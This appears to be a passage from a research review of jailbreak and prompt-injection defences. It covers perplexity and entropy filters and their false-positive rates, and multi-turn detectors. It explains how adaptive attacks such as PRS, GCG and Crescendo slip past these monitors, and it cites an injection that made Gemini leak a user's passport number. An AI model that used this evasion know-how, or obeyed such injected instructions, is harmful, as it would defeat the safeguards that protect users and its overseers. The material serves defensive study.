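TERM uses $C_t$ to rescale the update that the layer adds to the hidden state, multiplying it by

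$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. If $C_t$ is close to zero, the layer works almost normally. At $\omega_t = 0$ the layer adds nothing at the affected positions, and below zero it adds the reverse of its usual update. No threshold separates attacks from ordinary prompts.

TERM therefore has no detection rate, but one can compare how the model behaves with and without it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 38% of attempts without TERM and 97% with it, averaged over seven attacks. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. The gains were also large on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but resistance rose only from 67% to 68% on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma3-4B, resistance rose from 43% to 63%, but unnecessary refusals also increased, from 8.7% to 11.7%.

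An ablation on Llama-3.1-8B helps to separate the contribution of the entropy signal from that of the intervention:

| Version of TERM | Attacks resisted | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97% | 1% |
| No baseline from the prompt | 94% | 78% |
| No accumulation over time | 94% | 83% |
| No reversal of the layer's update | 42% | 3% |

Without reversal, the method barely improves on the undefended model, so most of the protection comes from reversal, a fairly drastic change to the layer. The baseline and the accumulation mainly keep the method from making that change on harmless requests. This is better evidence that the entropy signal is useful than the AUROC close to 1 in *TERM*'s test for choosing a layer. That test compares harmful requests with school mathematics problems, which differ in topic, style and probably length.

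The paper leaves adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. The prompt baseline would be an obvious target, because it comes partly from text the attacker writes. If an attacker could make attention entropy high in the last tokens of the prompt, equally high entropy during the reply would no longer count as a deviation.

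## False alarms in ordinary traffic

Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a modest false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. That rate depends on how often harmless text has high surprisal.

### Why innocent text can be surprising

A single typing error may be enough to cause a false alarm. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The extra letter raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does, and it would push a harmless sentence past the threshold of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tried. If GPT-2 splits "goodd" into "good" and "d", and the calculation skips the first token of the sentence, the "d" alone has a surprisal of about 13 nats, or a probability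 of about 1 in 470,000.

In a 100-token message averaging 3 nats per token, the same typo would raise the perplexity of the whole message only from 20 to 22, but that of a 10-token window containing the typo from 20 to 55.

Other text is unpredictable for any model, however good. Eight random digits in an order number have a total surprisal of at least 18 nats on average, because there are 100 million possibilities. Programmers often paste 40-character identifiers for versions of their code, which look like random strings of digits and the letters a to f. Each adds about 111 nats, compared with 180 for the 20-token suffix in the earlier examples. Web addresses often contain similar strings, and names and mathematical notation are partly arbitrary too. Subtracting entropy should help here, because the model's entropy is also high when its predictions reflect that a string is random.

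A single word can cause a false alarm even when it is common. Lin and Zeldes (2026), in *Expect the Unexpected?*, used a small version of GPT-2 to score 70,000 mentions of people, places and things in 16 genres of English. Out of context, "People" has a surprisal of 8.12, while "The tips of the noses of the aardvarks" averages 5.23 per token. The longer phrase contains a much rarer noun, but predictable words such as "of" and "the" lower the average. Mentions of people or things central to the text were only about 0.1 standard deviations more surprising than other mentions, and they were less surprising in a regression that controlled for length and position.

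### Languages the scorer knows poorly

A better scoring model can reduce false alarms on text that is predictable but poorly covered by the current scorer's training data. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained mostly on English, so it is poor at predicting both text in many other languages and names that have become common since then.

The choice of scoring model can affect the false-positive rate. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognize machine-written text, compares GPT-2 with GPT-Neo, a larger model trained on more varied data. The false-positive rate was 6.1 percentage points higher with GPT-2, and performance suffered most on multilingual text. The paper's explanation is that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probabilities outside English, which would also affect jailbreak filters that use it. The 6.1-point figure doesn't carry over to those filters, because a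 false positive in this test is a human text labelled as machine-written.

Tokenization adds to the problem because a vocabulary built mainly from English splits words in many other languages into short fragments, which changes both the number of tokens and their surprisal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left Finnish and Swahili out of one of their tests to avoid extreme tokenization effects. That is reasonable in a controlled experiment, but a public chatbot can't exclude people who write in those languages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend checking false-positive rates separately by language and subject.

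An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 95% of harmless prompts are in English and the filter flags 0.5% of them, while the other 5% are in a language where it flags 20%. The overall rate is about 1.5%, but two thirds of the false alarms come from the non-English prompts. People who make more spelling mistakes, such as language learners or people with dyslexia, would presumably also be falsely flagged more often.

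### Spikes at the start of a sentence

Surprisal also jumps at predictable places in well-written text. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2025) measured it around sentence and paragraph boundaries in six languages. In German, it averaged 1.07 for the last token of a sentence and 7.06 for the first token of the next. At paragraph boundaries, it rose from 1.47 to 7.75. The pattern was similar in the other languages. One likely reason is that a sentence often ends with a predictable full stop, while the next one may introduce a new person or topic.

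The first token of a sentence or list item tends to have high surprisal, so a detector that looks for a single high value will find one in almost any prompt. Text with many short sentences or list items also has a higher average surprisal. If the first token of each sentence has a surprisal of 7 nats and every other token 2.5, the perplexity is about 30 for sentences of 5 tokens and about 15 for sentences of 25.

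Predicting these jumps and subtracting them would still leave much of the variation. Tsipidi and colleagues fitted a model of German surprisal that included the distance to the nearest boundary, then added regular waves matched to the length of each clause-like unit. Adding the waves reduced the mean squared error only from 12.4 to 11.3, or a typical error of about 3.4 per token.

Context reduces the spikes. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) scored illustrated stories in 13 languages with and without the preceding text and pictures. Context lowered surprisal most at the start of sentences and paragraphs. In a separate test on captions, when the model had only the text, the words of "A polar bear is swimming" had surprisals of 10.34, 7.87, 0.08, 0.98 and 2.95. The first two words accounted for 82% of the total. When the model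 also had the picture, the surprisal of "polar" fell from 7.87 to 0.49.

A filter that scores each message alone will produce larger spikes than one that includes the conversation. A text-only scorer such as GPT-2 also lacks context when a user asks about an uploaded photograph. Giving the scorer more context reduces these false alarms, but it may also make gradual manipulation harder to detect.

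### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real, or precision, depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and the detector has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and that a filter catches every attack but also flags 8.9% of ordinary prompts. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reports that rate as the average for its windowed filter. In a million prompts, the filter would flag all 1,000 attacks and about 88,900 ordinary prompts, so only 1.1% of its alarms would be real.

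The next table compares this filter with CPD Online on Llama-2-7B, using the rates derived earlier, and with a hypothetical detector that misses half the attacks but rarely flags anything else.

| Detector | Real alarms if half of prompts are attacks | If 1 in 100 is | If 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 100%, flags 8.9% of ordinary prompts | 92% | 10% | 1.1% |
| CPD Online: catches 85%, flags 22% | 79% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
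| Hypothetical: catches 50%, flags 0.1% | 99.8% | 83% | 33% |

The first two detectors look good on a balanced benchmark but would be nearly useless for blocking prompts in real traffic. An operator would do much better with the third. When attacks are rare, halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles precision, while raising recall from 85% to 100% increases precision by less than a fifth.

An operator handling normal traffic would choose a stricter threshold and catch fewer attacks, so the 22% isn't a forecast for that setting. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of innocent data, and calls even that rate high. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

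### False alarms over a long conversation

False alarms add up over the turns of a conversation, just as they do over the windows of a long prompt. If the false-positive rate is 0.5% per turn and the turns are independent, about 22% of innocent 50-turn conversations will have at least one false alarm, and a system that ended conversations at the first alarm would cut them off.

Turns in real conversations aren't independent, because someone who pastes code in one turn will probably do so again. This usually concentrates the false alarms in fewer conversations. Suppose the detector flags 40% of the turns in 1% of conversations and 0.1% of the turns in the rest. The average is still 0.5% per turn, but only about 6% of 50-turn conversations now have at least one false alarm. The 1% with the high rate get about 20 each, which makes the detector unusable in those conversations.

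Dependence between turns can't raise the share of conversations with a false alarm much above what it would be under independence. With 50 turns and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per turn, that share can't exceed 25%, because the expected number of false alarms per conversation is 0.25. For the same reason, a rate of 0.02% per turn keeps the share at or below 1%, whatever the dependence. Checking such a low rate requires a very large sample, since 10,000 innocent turns would produce only two false alarms on average.

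The false-alarm rate may also change during a conversation. In the illustrated stories, average surprisal fell as the preceding text grew longer. If chats behave similarly, a single threshold will flag too many opening messages and too few later ones. An operator could set separate thresholds for early and late turns, but would then have less data for each.

### Calibrating on a deployment's own traffic

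Because the false-positive rate depends so much on the users, an operator should set the threshold on prompts from the same service. To flag 0.1% of innocent prompts, the operator scores a large sample of them and picks the value that only 0.1% exceed. With 1,000 prompts, only one lies above the threshold, so its position depends on a single example. With 100,000, about 100 prompts lie above it, and the resulting false-positive rate will typically be within about 10% of the target.

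The sample used to set the threshold should be representative but contain few attacks, which is hard to ensure because the operator doesn't know in advance which prompts are attacks. Someone can check for them by reading at least part of the most surprising 0.1%. But an attacker could exploit a threshold that updates automatically. If the software always flags the most surprising 0.5% of traffic and an attack campaign makes up 1% of prompts, at least half of the campaign's prompts will go unflagged, however obvious they are.

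Calibration also goes out of date. A new coding feature, a launch in another country or the start of the school year can change what people write. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a fixed threshold initially flags 0.5% of innocent prompts, a rise in the mean score of half a standard deviation increases the rate to 1.9%. A rise of a full standard deviation increases it to 5.8%, more than ten times the original rate.

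Changes to the model or its system prompt can also affect the false-positive rate. If the deployed model supplies the probabilities, updating it changes every score. CPD Online takes its baseline from the system prompt, so rewriting the prompt could change the false-positive rate even if the users and model stay the same. A fixed reference model avoids both problems but becomes more outdated as people's language changes.

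Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that a strong shift in innocent traffic could require recalibration. In their tests with higher-perplexity prompts, CPD Online held up much better than windowed perplexity. But they retuned the thresholds each time, so the tests don't show what happens when an operator keeps the old threshold.

### Using surprisal to decide when to call a content filter

A false alarm does much less harm if the system doesn't block the prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest having another model paraphrase suspicious prompts. Paraphrasing should preserve the meaning of an ordinary request, but it would probably stop an optimized string of tokens from working. The detector can also score every prompt and send only those above a threshold to a slower content filter, which makes the final decision.

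Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online as a gate for two versions of Llama Guard on their stream of 17,297 prompts, which included 724 attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, the gate saved 22% of the calls to the first version and 17% of those to the second. They also report the highest savings at which F1, rounded to two decimals, stayed at its best value:

| | Calls saved | Precision | Recall | F1 |
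|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | none | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 1 with CPD Online | 42% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 1 with a 5-token perplexity window | 18% | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 2 alone | none | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 2 with CPD Online | 34% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 2 with a 10-token perplexity window | 14% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

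For the first version, the gate saved 7,301 calls. At 0.55 seconds each, that saved about 67 of the 159 minutes of processing. Whole-prompt perplexity saved only eight calls, which isn't surprising, because the ordinary prompts in this stream had deliberately high perplexity.

The gate forwarded nearly 10,000 prompts, of which at most 724 were attacks, so it must have flagged at least 56% of the ordinary ones. That rate would be far too high for a detector that blocks prompts, but it is acceptable here because Llama Guard clears most of those prompts. The gate also reduced Llama Guard's own false alarms from roughly 180 to 140, as estimated from the rounded precision and recall.

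In exchange, the system missed about 20 more attacks with the first version and 15 more with the second. The loss doesn't show in F1 because higher precision offsets it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with the cost of a call.

The savings could be quite different in a real deployment. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the thresholds on the same stream they used to measure the savings, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. But ordinary prompts with lower entropy might let the gate skip more calls. They set the share of attacks at 4.2% to match chatbot logs, where 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe, but optimized suffixes are presumably a small part of those inputs. The stream also contained no jailbreaks written by people.

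This last omission matters most, because every attack that the gate misses also skips the content filter. A fluent role-play prompt could keep entropy low and so avoid a filter that would have flagged its content. Alshaalan and Rodrigues conclude that gating extends coverage to attacks that target both the model and Llama Guard. The setup in the table can't do this, because it flags a prompt only if both stages do, and so misses every attack that Llama Guard alone would miss. To extend coverage, the system would have to act on some of the gate's alarms even when Llama Guard doesn't flag the prompt, and the false alarms would then matter again.

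An operator can at least estimate how many attacks the gate misses by also sending a random sample of the skipped prompts to the content filter. Checking 5% of them would have taken about 365 extra calls on this stream. If the filter finds many attacks in the sample, the gate's threshold is too high or attackers have learned to stay below it.

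## Fluent attacks that pass perplexity detectors

Some jailbreaks pass a perplexity filter simply because people wrote them in ordinary prose. Others, called adaptive attacks, pass because the attacker knew about the filter and designed the text to evade it. A stricter threshold or a better scoring model can help against adaptive attacks, but does little against text that is no more surprising than everyday writing.

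### Jailbreaks in ordinary prose

The 100 jailbreak prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions* come mainly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Many use role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. The researchers gave each prompt to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and recorded the outcome at five filter thresholds. This produced the 3,000 records mentioned earlier, which include 346 successful jailbreaks and no detections.

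This result is less certain than 3,000 tests would suggest, because each prompt is counted 30 times. A prompt's perplexity under a reference model doesn't depend on which model answers it, and a prompt that passes the lowest threshold also passes the other four, so the test amounts to 100 prompts at a single threshold. Zero detections in 100 independent prompts is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 3%, while zero in 3,000 would rule out anything above 0.1%. The practical conclusion stands, because a filter that catches 3% of attacks is almost as useless as one that catches none.

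The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 11.5% with the filter. The filter never flagged anything, so it can't have caused this difference. Individual models changed much more and in both directions. Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11%, while Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%. The likely causes are random variation in the replies or some other difference between the runs. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 1.2%, for example, corresponds to 6 of its 500 records. Each prompt was tested at five thresholds and 6 isn't a multiple of 5, so at least one prompt must have succeeded at some thresholds and failed at others. The study also attributes a 14-point rise on Phi-4 to a different defence, SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt. That explanation is less convincing given that Phi-4's rate fell 13 points with a filter that flagged nothing.

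The detector also differs from a standard perplexity filter. The study describes a "token-ratio" detector with a 10-token sliding window and thresholds from 2 to 10. These thresholds can't be perplexities, because almost any English prompt has a window with a perplexity above 10. They are presumably multiples of some baseline. If the baseline is the prompt's own average, a prompt that is equally odd throughout would pass too. The study also lists 803 records that the heuristic "filtered" without any signal above the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with zero detections.

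*Breaking the Assumptions* goes further and claims that the boundary is inverted, with attacks having the same perplexity as innocent text or lower. It concludes that no threshold could catch them without flagging most innocent prompts. But it gives no perplexities for innocent prompts, and zero detections could mean that all five thresholds were too high.

Other evidence does support an overlap. Alon and Kamfonas found that human-written jailbreaks had perplexities similar to those of everyday prose. Overlap is worse for the defender than inversion, because if attacks had lower perplexity than innocent text, the filter could flag low values instead. The coded Cipher prompts do show inversion, and flagging low values for them would give an AUROC of 0.993 on Llama-2-7B.

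CPD Online can catch many fluent suffixes, but a role-play prompt that reads naturally throughout may contain no lasting rise in entropy.

Perplexity filters catch some fluent attacks but miss others. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a GPT-2 perplexity filter left the success rates of three fluent attacks unchanged, while Llama Guard lowered all of them. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter with a 10-token sliding window and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On Qwen-7B, the filter cut the success rate of wordy prompts written by another language model from 70% to 20%, but that of short, reworded requests only from 87% to 84%. The wordy prompts were several times as long as the original requests, so they had many more windows in which perplexity could spike. Depending on which of 13 models scored the prompts, average success after filtering ranged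 from 0% to 31% for GCG's gibberish, but only from 38% to 42% for the reworded requests.

### Attacks designed around the filter

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, tested defences on a deliberately simple rule that the model must never write the word "purple". It is always clear whether a reply breaks this rule, so any failure is due to the defence and not to how a violation is defined. They fine-tuned three open models to avoid the word, then added a filter on the perplexity of the whole prompt.

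The combination of a filter and a fine-tuned model blocked every attempt that used ordinary GCG suffixes. When the attack took the filter into account, the combination blocked 0% of attempts on an instruction-tuned Llama, 7% on Vicuna and 24% on Llama-2-chat. The adaptive prompts exploited dilution, and almost all of them had lower perplexity than any prompt without a suffix. Having to get past the filter made the attack somewhat less reliable on Llama-2-chat, since the fine-tuned models alone had blocked at most 3.5% of attempts.

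Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped these prompts. If nearly all the adaptive prompts have lower perplexity than every natural one, a rule that flags unusually low values would separate the two groups almost perfectly. The rule wouldn't work for long, because an attacker who knew about it could avoid both extremes. A windowed filter would be a better response to dilution, but the study tested only whole-prompt perplexity.

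Google's tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* include both ordinary and adaptive attacks. The attacks use hidden instructions that tell Gemini to send the user's passport number to someone else. Of the three attack methods, beam search produces unreadable strings, while TAP and Actor Critic produce readable instructions. The next table gives the attack success rates on Gemini 2.0, with the detection threshold set for 1% false positives.

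| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack prepared without it | Filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (unreadable) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

The filter caught about 70% of the unreadable strings on Gemini 1.5, but here it made almost no difference to their success rate. The change of model may partly explain this, but the two tests also measure different things. The detection rate covers all the strings that an attack produced, while the success rate covers only the best one. If a filter catches each string with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten strings passes is 97%. An attacker who can try several strings and keep the one that works therefore gains a lot from a fairly small miss rate.

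Two of the three attacks did worse when they took the filter into account. Google suspects that some defences make the attacker's search harder without making the system safer, because the search gets poor feedback and settles on a weak attack when stronger ones exist. A defender should therefore assume the higher of each attack's two success rates, which is nearly 100% for beam search and TAP.

A defence that ignored the suspicious text did far better. A separate model judged whether Gemini's planned action made sense given the user's request, and no adaptive attack succeeded more than 3% of the time. The test favoured this defence, because sending out a passport number has little to do with what the user asked for. The defence might well miss an attack whose aim resembles the user's own, such as forwarding emails to the wrong address.

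### Comparing attacks at equal fluency

Success rates are hard to compare across papers because researchers measure fluency with different language models and give their attacks very different amounts of computation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes common rules that count an attack only if it passes a fixed fluency test and measure its computation as the total number of arithmetic operations, including those of any helper models.

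The fluency test uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. Its probabilities come from counting:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where $C$ is the number of times a token or a pair of tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Boreiko and colleagues add one to the count of every possible pair, so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

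$$\text{PPL}_2 = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt passes if every window in it has a perplexity below 38,276, as 99.9% of windows in natural text do. In a separate collection of ordinary instructions, about 99.9% of prompts passed.

A bigram model ignores nearly all context, so its score is a poor measure of how well text is written. But the score is the same whichever model is under attack, computing it takes only a lookup table, and it can be traced to the pairs of tokens that raised it. Boreiko and colleagues also tried longer sequences, but these separated natural text from GCG suffixes less well because many sequences of three or more tokens in natural text are missing from the counts.

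The limit is very permissive, allowing an average surprisal of 10.55 nats per token. Suppose a token occurs a million times in the data and a certain other token never follows it. The bigram model uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which has 32,000 tokens, so the added counts give this pair a probability of 1 in 1,032,000, which is a surprisal of 13.8 nats. A window with three such pairs and four ordinary ones at 5 nats each averages 8.8 nats and passes.

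Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The table gives average success rates, where PRS is the template-and-random-search attack from *JailbreakBench*.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, unchanged attack | Filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

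The 1% for GCG is the average across the ten models. The paper reports 9%, which appears to be the sum of their results.

PRS and GCG recovered most of their success when their searches were restricted to suffixes within the filter's limit, so testing only unchanged attacks overstates how well the filter stops optimized suffixes. PRS still succeeded far more often than the attacks designed to produce readable text. This ranking doesn't hold for every model, since TAP's readable instructions succeeded almost every time on Gemini 2.0.

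The PRS suffixes that passed the bigram test were not fluent. Their median perplexity under Llama-2-7B, measured in 8-token windows, fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, still far above that of normal prose. A windowed filter with Llama 2 as the scorer would probably have caught them, so Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to such a filter.

### What a filter costs the attacker

A filter that attackers can evade may still be useful if evading it takes a lot of computation. Boreiko and colleagues measured how much it takes on 50 harmful requests against Llama-2-7B, with each filter set to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts. Without a filter, PRS succeeded on 90% of the requests and needed a median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. With the bigram filter, it succeeded on 62% and needed 1.5 times as much computation as without a filter. With a windowed filter that used Llama-2-7B's own perplexity,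 it also succeeded on 62% but needed 6.8 times as much. The prompts that passed the windowed filter also passed a whole-prompt filter.

Even with these multiples, the attacks require little computation. On a graphics processor that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the median attack would take about 1.4 minutes without a filter, 2.2 minutes with the bigram filter and 10 minutes with the windowed one. Larger target models would require more computation, but the ratios between these times would stay roughly the same.

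Boreiko and colleagues think the extra computation gives a false sense of security, because the attack succeeds just as often against the windowed filter as against the bigram filter if the attacker searches for longer. That seems slightly too harsh, since the filters did reduce success by almost a third. But the protection weakens as attackers' search methods improve. In 2023, Jain and colleagues' adaptive search produced few suffixes that passed a windowed filter, even for a chatbot with little safety training. Two years later, PRS could pass one and still jailbreak Llama 2 more than half the time.

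An attacker may also need to pay for the search only once. Google estimates that creating a highly effective injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. The same text worked on most of 500 test conversations that were not used in the search. A filter that made the search ten times as expensive would still leave the total under $100, which would deter few criminals if they could spread it over hundreds of victims.

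The filter is more valuable against people who copy a published suffix and lack the skill or patience to adapt it. It cuts their success rate with PRS from 89% to zero, a real benefit from a check that takes so little compute. It does not stop people who copy role-play prompts from Reddit, which are free, already pass the filter and require even less skill.

A defender could try to make these attacks harder by tightening the threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues set the bigram filter to pass only 95% of natural text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But flagging 5% of ordinary text would be far too much for most services, and the false positives would disproportionately affect people who write in languages such as German and Finnish. Even at the permissive 99.9% setting, the filter rejected 29% of a set of requests translated into German and 69% of those translated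 into Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. A tighter threshold would raise these rates further.

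## Manipulation spread over many turns

An attacker can also avoid unusual text by dividing a forbidden request among several ordinary messages. In Crescendo, a method that Mark Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, each message builds on the model's last reply and moves slightly closer to the goal. If the model refuses, the attacker, either a person or a second language model, rephrases that step and continues.

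Spreading manipulation over many turns works on models that resist direct attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, four of the six open models refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks. Attacks spread over four turns succeeded 5% to 76% of the time, depending on which of those four models they targeted.

Scoring each message given the whole conversation can hide the escalation. Suppose the last request has 20 tokens that would average 4 nats each as an opening message, but only 2.5 nats after nine turns on the same subject. The earlier turns make the request 30 nats less surprising in total and lower its average to that of the fluent text in the earlier examples. Scoring the message alone restores the average of 4 nats, but many innocent opening questions would score as high. Later messages are also often short and incomplete ("and the other one?"), so their perplexity out of context is mostly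 noise.

### Adding up harmfulness scores

When each message is only slightly suspicious, a monitor can add up the evidence over the conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested this with a CUSUM, the running sum that CPD Online uses within a single prompt. After each turn, either a keyword list (in half the records) or a language model (in the other half) rated how harmful the turn was. The monitor converted the rating into a log-likelihood ratio between harmful and harmless turns and added it to the sum. The sum was therefore based on judgements about content rather than on surprisal.

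The test covered 6,000 four-turn conversations, of which 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 (12.1%) of the successful jailbreaks and 523 (15.1%) of the other 3,474 conversations, so alarms were slightly more common when the attack failed. The alarm rate for each model also didn't match how often attacks on it succeeded. Gemma 4 had the most alarms (27% of conversations), although only 21% of the attacks on it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 had alarms in 13% of conversations, while 76% of the attacks on it succeeded.

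The paper calls the 15.1% a false-positive rate, but the 3,474 conversations appear to be failed attacks, so this figure doesn't show how often the monitor would flag innocent users. If the monitor halted conversations at an alarm, as designed, some of the 523 flagged conversations may be attacks that it stopped. Counting every attempt as an attack, the monitor caught 829 of 6,000, or 13.8%, which is still poor, and its false-positive rate is unknown. The monitoring framework had reached a 93% success rate on a different benchmark, which the paper attributes to the individual steps of those attacks being more suspicious.

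Suppose a detector gets four independent, normally distributed scores per conversation and is allowed to flag 1% of innocent conversations. It can either add the scores or use only the highest one.

| Effect of the attack on the scores | Attacks caught by the sum | Attacks caught by the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn rises by 1 standard deviation | 37% | 13% |
| Only the last turn rises, by 3 standard deviations | 20% | 58% |
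| No turn rises | 1% | 1% |

Accumulating scores over turns helps only if each harmful turn shifts the score. When all the evidence is in one turn, including the others adds noise. The same would hold for a CUSUM on surprisal. If every message is as predictable as in an innocent conversation, more turns don't help.

### Gradients across a conversation

GradSafe is a detector that needs access to the model's parameters. It appends the word "Sure" to the user's text and computes the gradient of that word's surprisal, meaning how much the surprisal would change with a small change in each parameter. Known harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches their average direction. It uses only the parameters that best separate harmful from harmless prompts.

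Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to conversations with Llama-3.1-8B. They slid a window over the user's messages, scored the text in each window and kept the highest score. The attacks were 537 conversations written by people and 149 successful ones that Crescendo generated automatically. They compared these with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Llama Guard 3, the content filter in the test, also received only the user's messages.

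| AUROC | 1 message | 3 messages | 7 messages | All messages at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, human-written attacks | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GradSafe, automated attacks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard 3, human-written attacks | – | 0.45 | – | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 3, automated attacks | 0.14 | 0.15 | – | 0.19 |

An AUROC of 0.31 means that in about 69% of pairs, the ordinary conversation was scored as more dangerous than the attack. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.69, but would lower it for human-written attacks from 0.76 to 0.24. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attack is coming can't tell which rule to use.

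Sheta and colleagues found that the successful automated attacks used neutral, formal language and rarely stated the final request. The harmful content was in the model's replies, which the detector didn't read. Real users, however, sometimes write emotional messages or ask about sensitive subjects, and some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates.

Conversation length may also have contributed. The automated attacks had 3.1 user messages on average, while 63% of the WildChat conversations had more than three, because the researchers had matched them to the human-written attacks. Conversations with more messages have more windows, and so more chances of a high maximum. Length can't be the whole explanation, since scoring all messages at once involves no maximum and still gave 0.32.

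At a false-positive rate of 10%, GradSafe caught 51% of the human-written attacks when given single messages. Llama Guard 3, given three-message windows, caught 8% of the human-written attacks and none of the automated ones. These are serious misses for a filter that has to act before the model replies. But Meta also designed Llama Guard to check replies, and a filter that does so could still catch harmful content after the model writes it.

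The results depended just as much on the choice of innocent conversations. The three-message detector reached an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 conversations that another model had written about cooking, travel and similar topics. But the threshold that worked best in that test flagged 91% of the real innocent conversations, compared with 9% of the model-written ones. The results also did not carry over to Qwen2.5-7B, where the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every window length.

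On Llama, adding more messages made detection worse, probably because harmless messages diluted the signal. Sheta and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting a baseline for the context, but the AUROC fell from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72. Subtracting a baseline is also an obvious idea for surprisal detectors, and it could make them worse too.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

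Earlier messages are more useful when an attack can't be understood without them. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a detector that compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples. The attacks used a cipher to replace words and spread the instructions over several turns. The detector classified conversations more accurately when it scored all the user's messages so far than when it scored only the latest one.

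A classifier can also learn which turns matter. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) describe one with two levels in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. The first level converts each message into a numerical summary. The second compares these summaries across the conversation and can also use individual words. They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, 5,856 of them jailbreaks.

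| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Safe conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same message encoder, but with the summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

Averaging the summaries loses much of the benefit, which again suggests that evidence from a few turns gets diluted. The low result for Llama 3.3 is harder to interpret because it was a different model and also received less of the conversation.

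The classifier's results are by far the best among these methods, but its 2.8% false alarm rate is still high. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, only about 3% of the alarms would be real. The test data was also fairly similar to the training data. Hu and colleagues removed overlapping conversations, but most of the safe ones in both sets came from the same public collections, and the types of attack largely matched. Unfamiliar attacks might be much harder to catch.

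It is also unclear how early the classifier would raise an alarm. The paper defines the detection delay as the first turn at which the score passes the threshold, but it reports accuracy for conversations up to the last user message. By then, the model may already have given most of the harmful information.

### The path of a conversation

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) looked for a warning sign in how a conversation moves between subjects. They used an encoder to convert each message into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so that a conversation became a path. They then measured properties such as the path's length, the distance between its ends and how long it continued in one direction.

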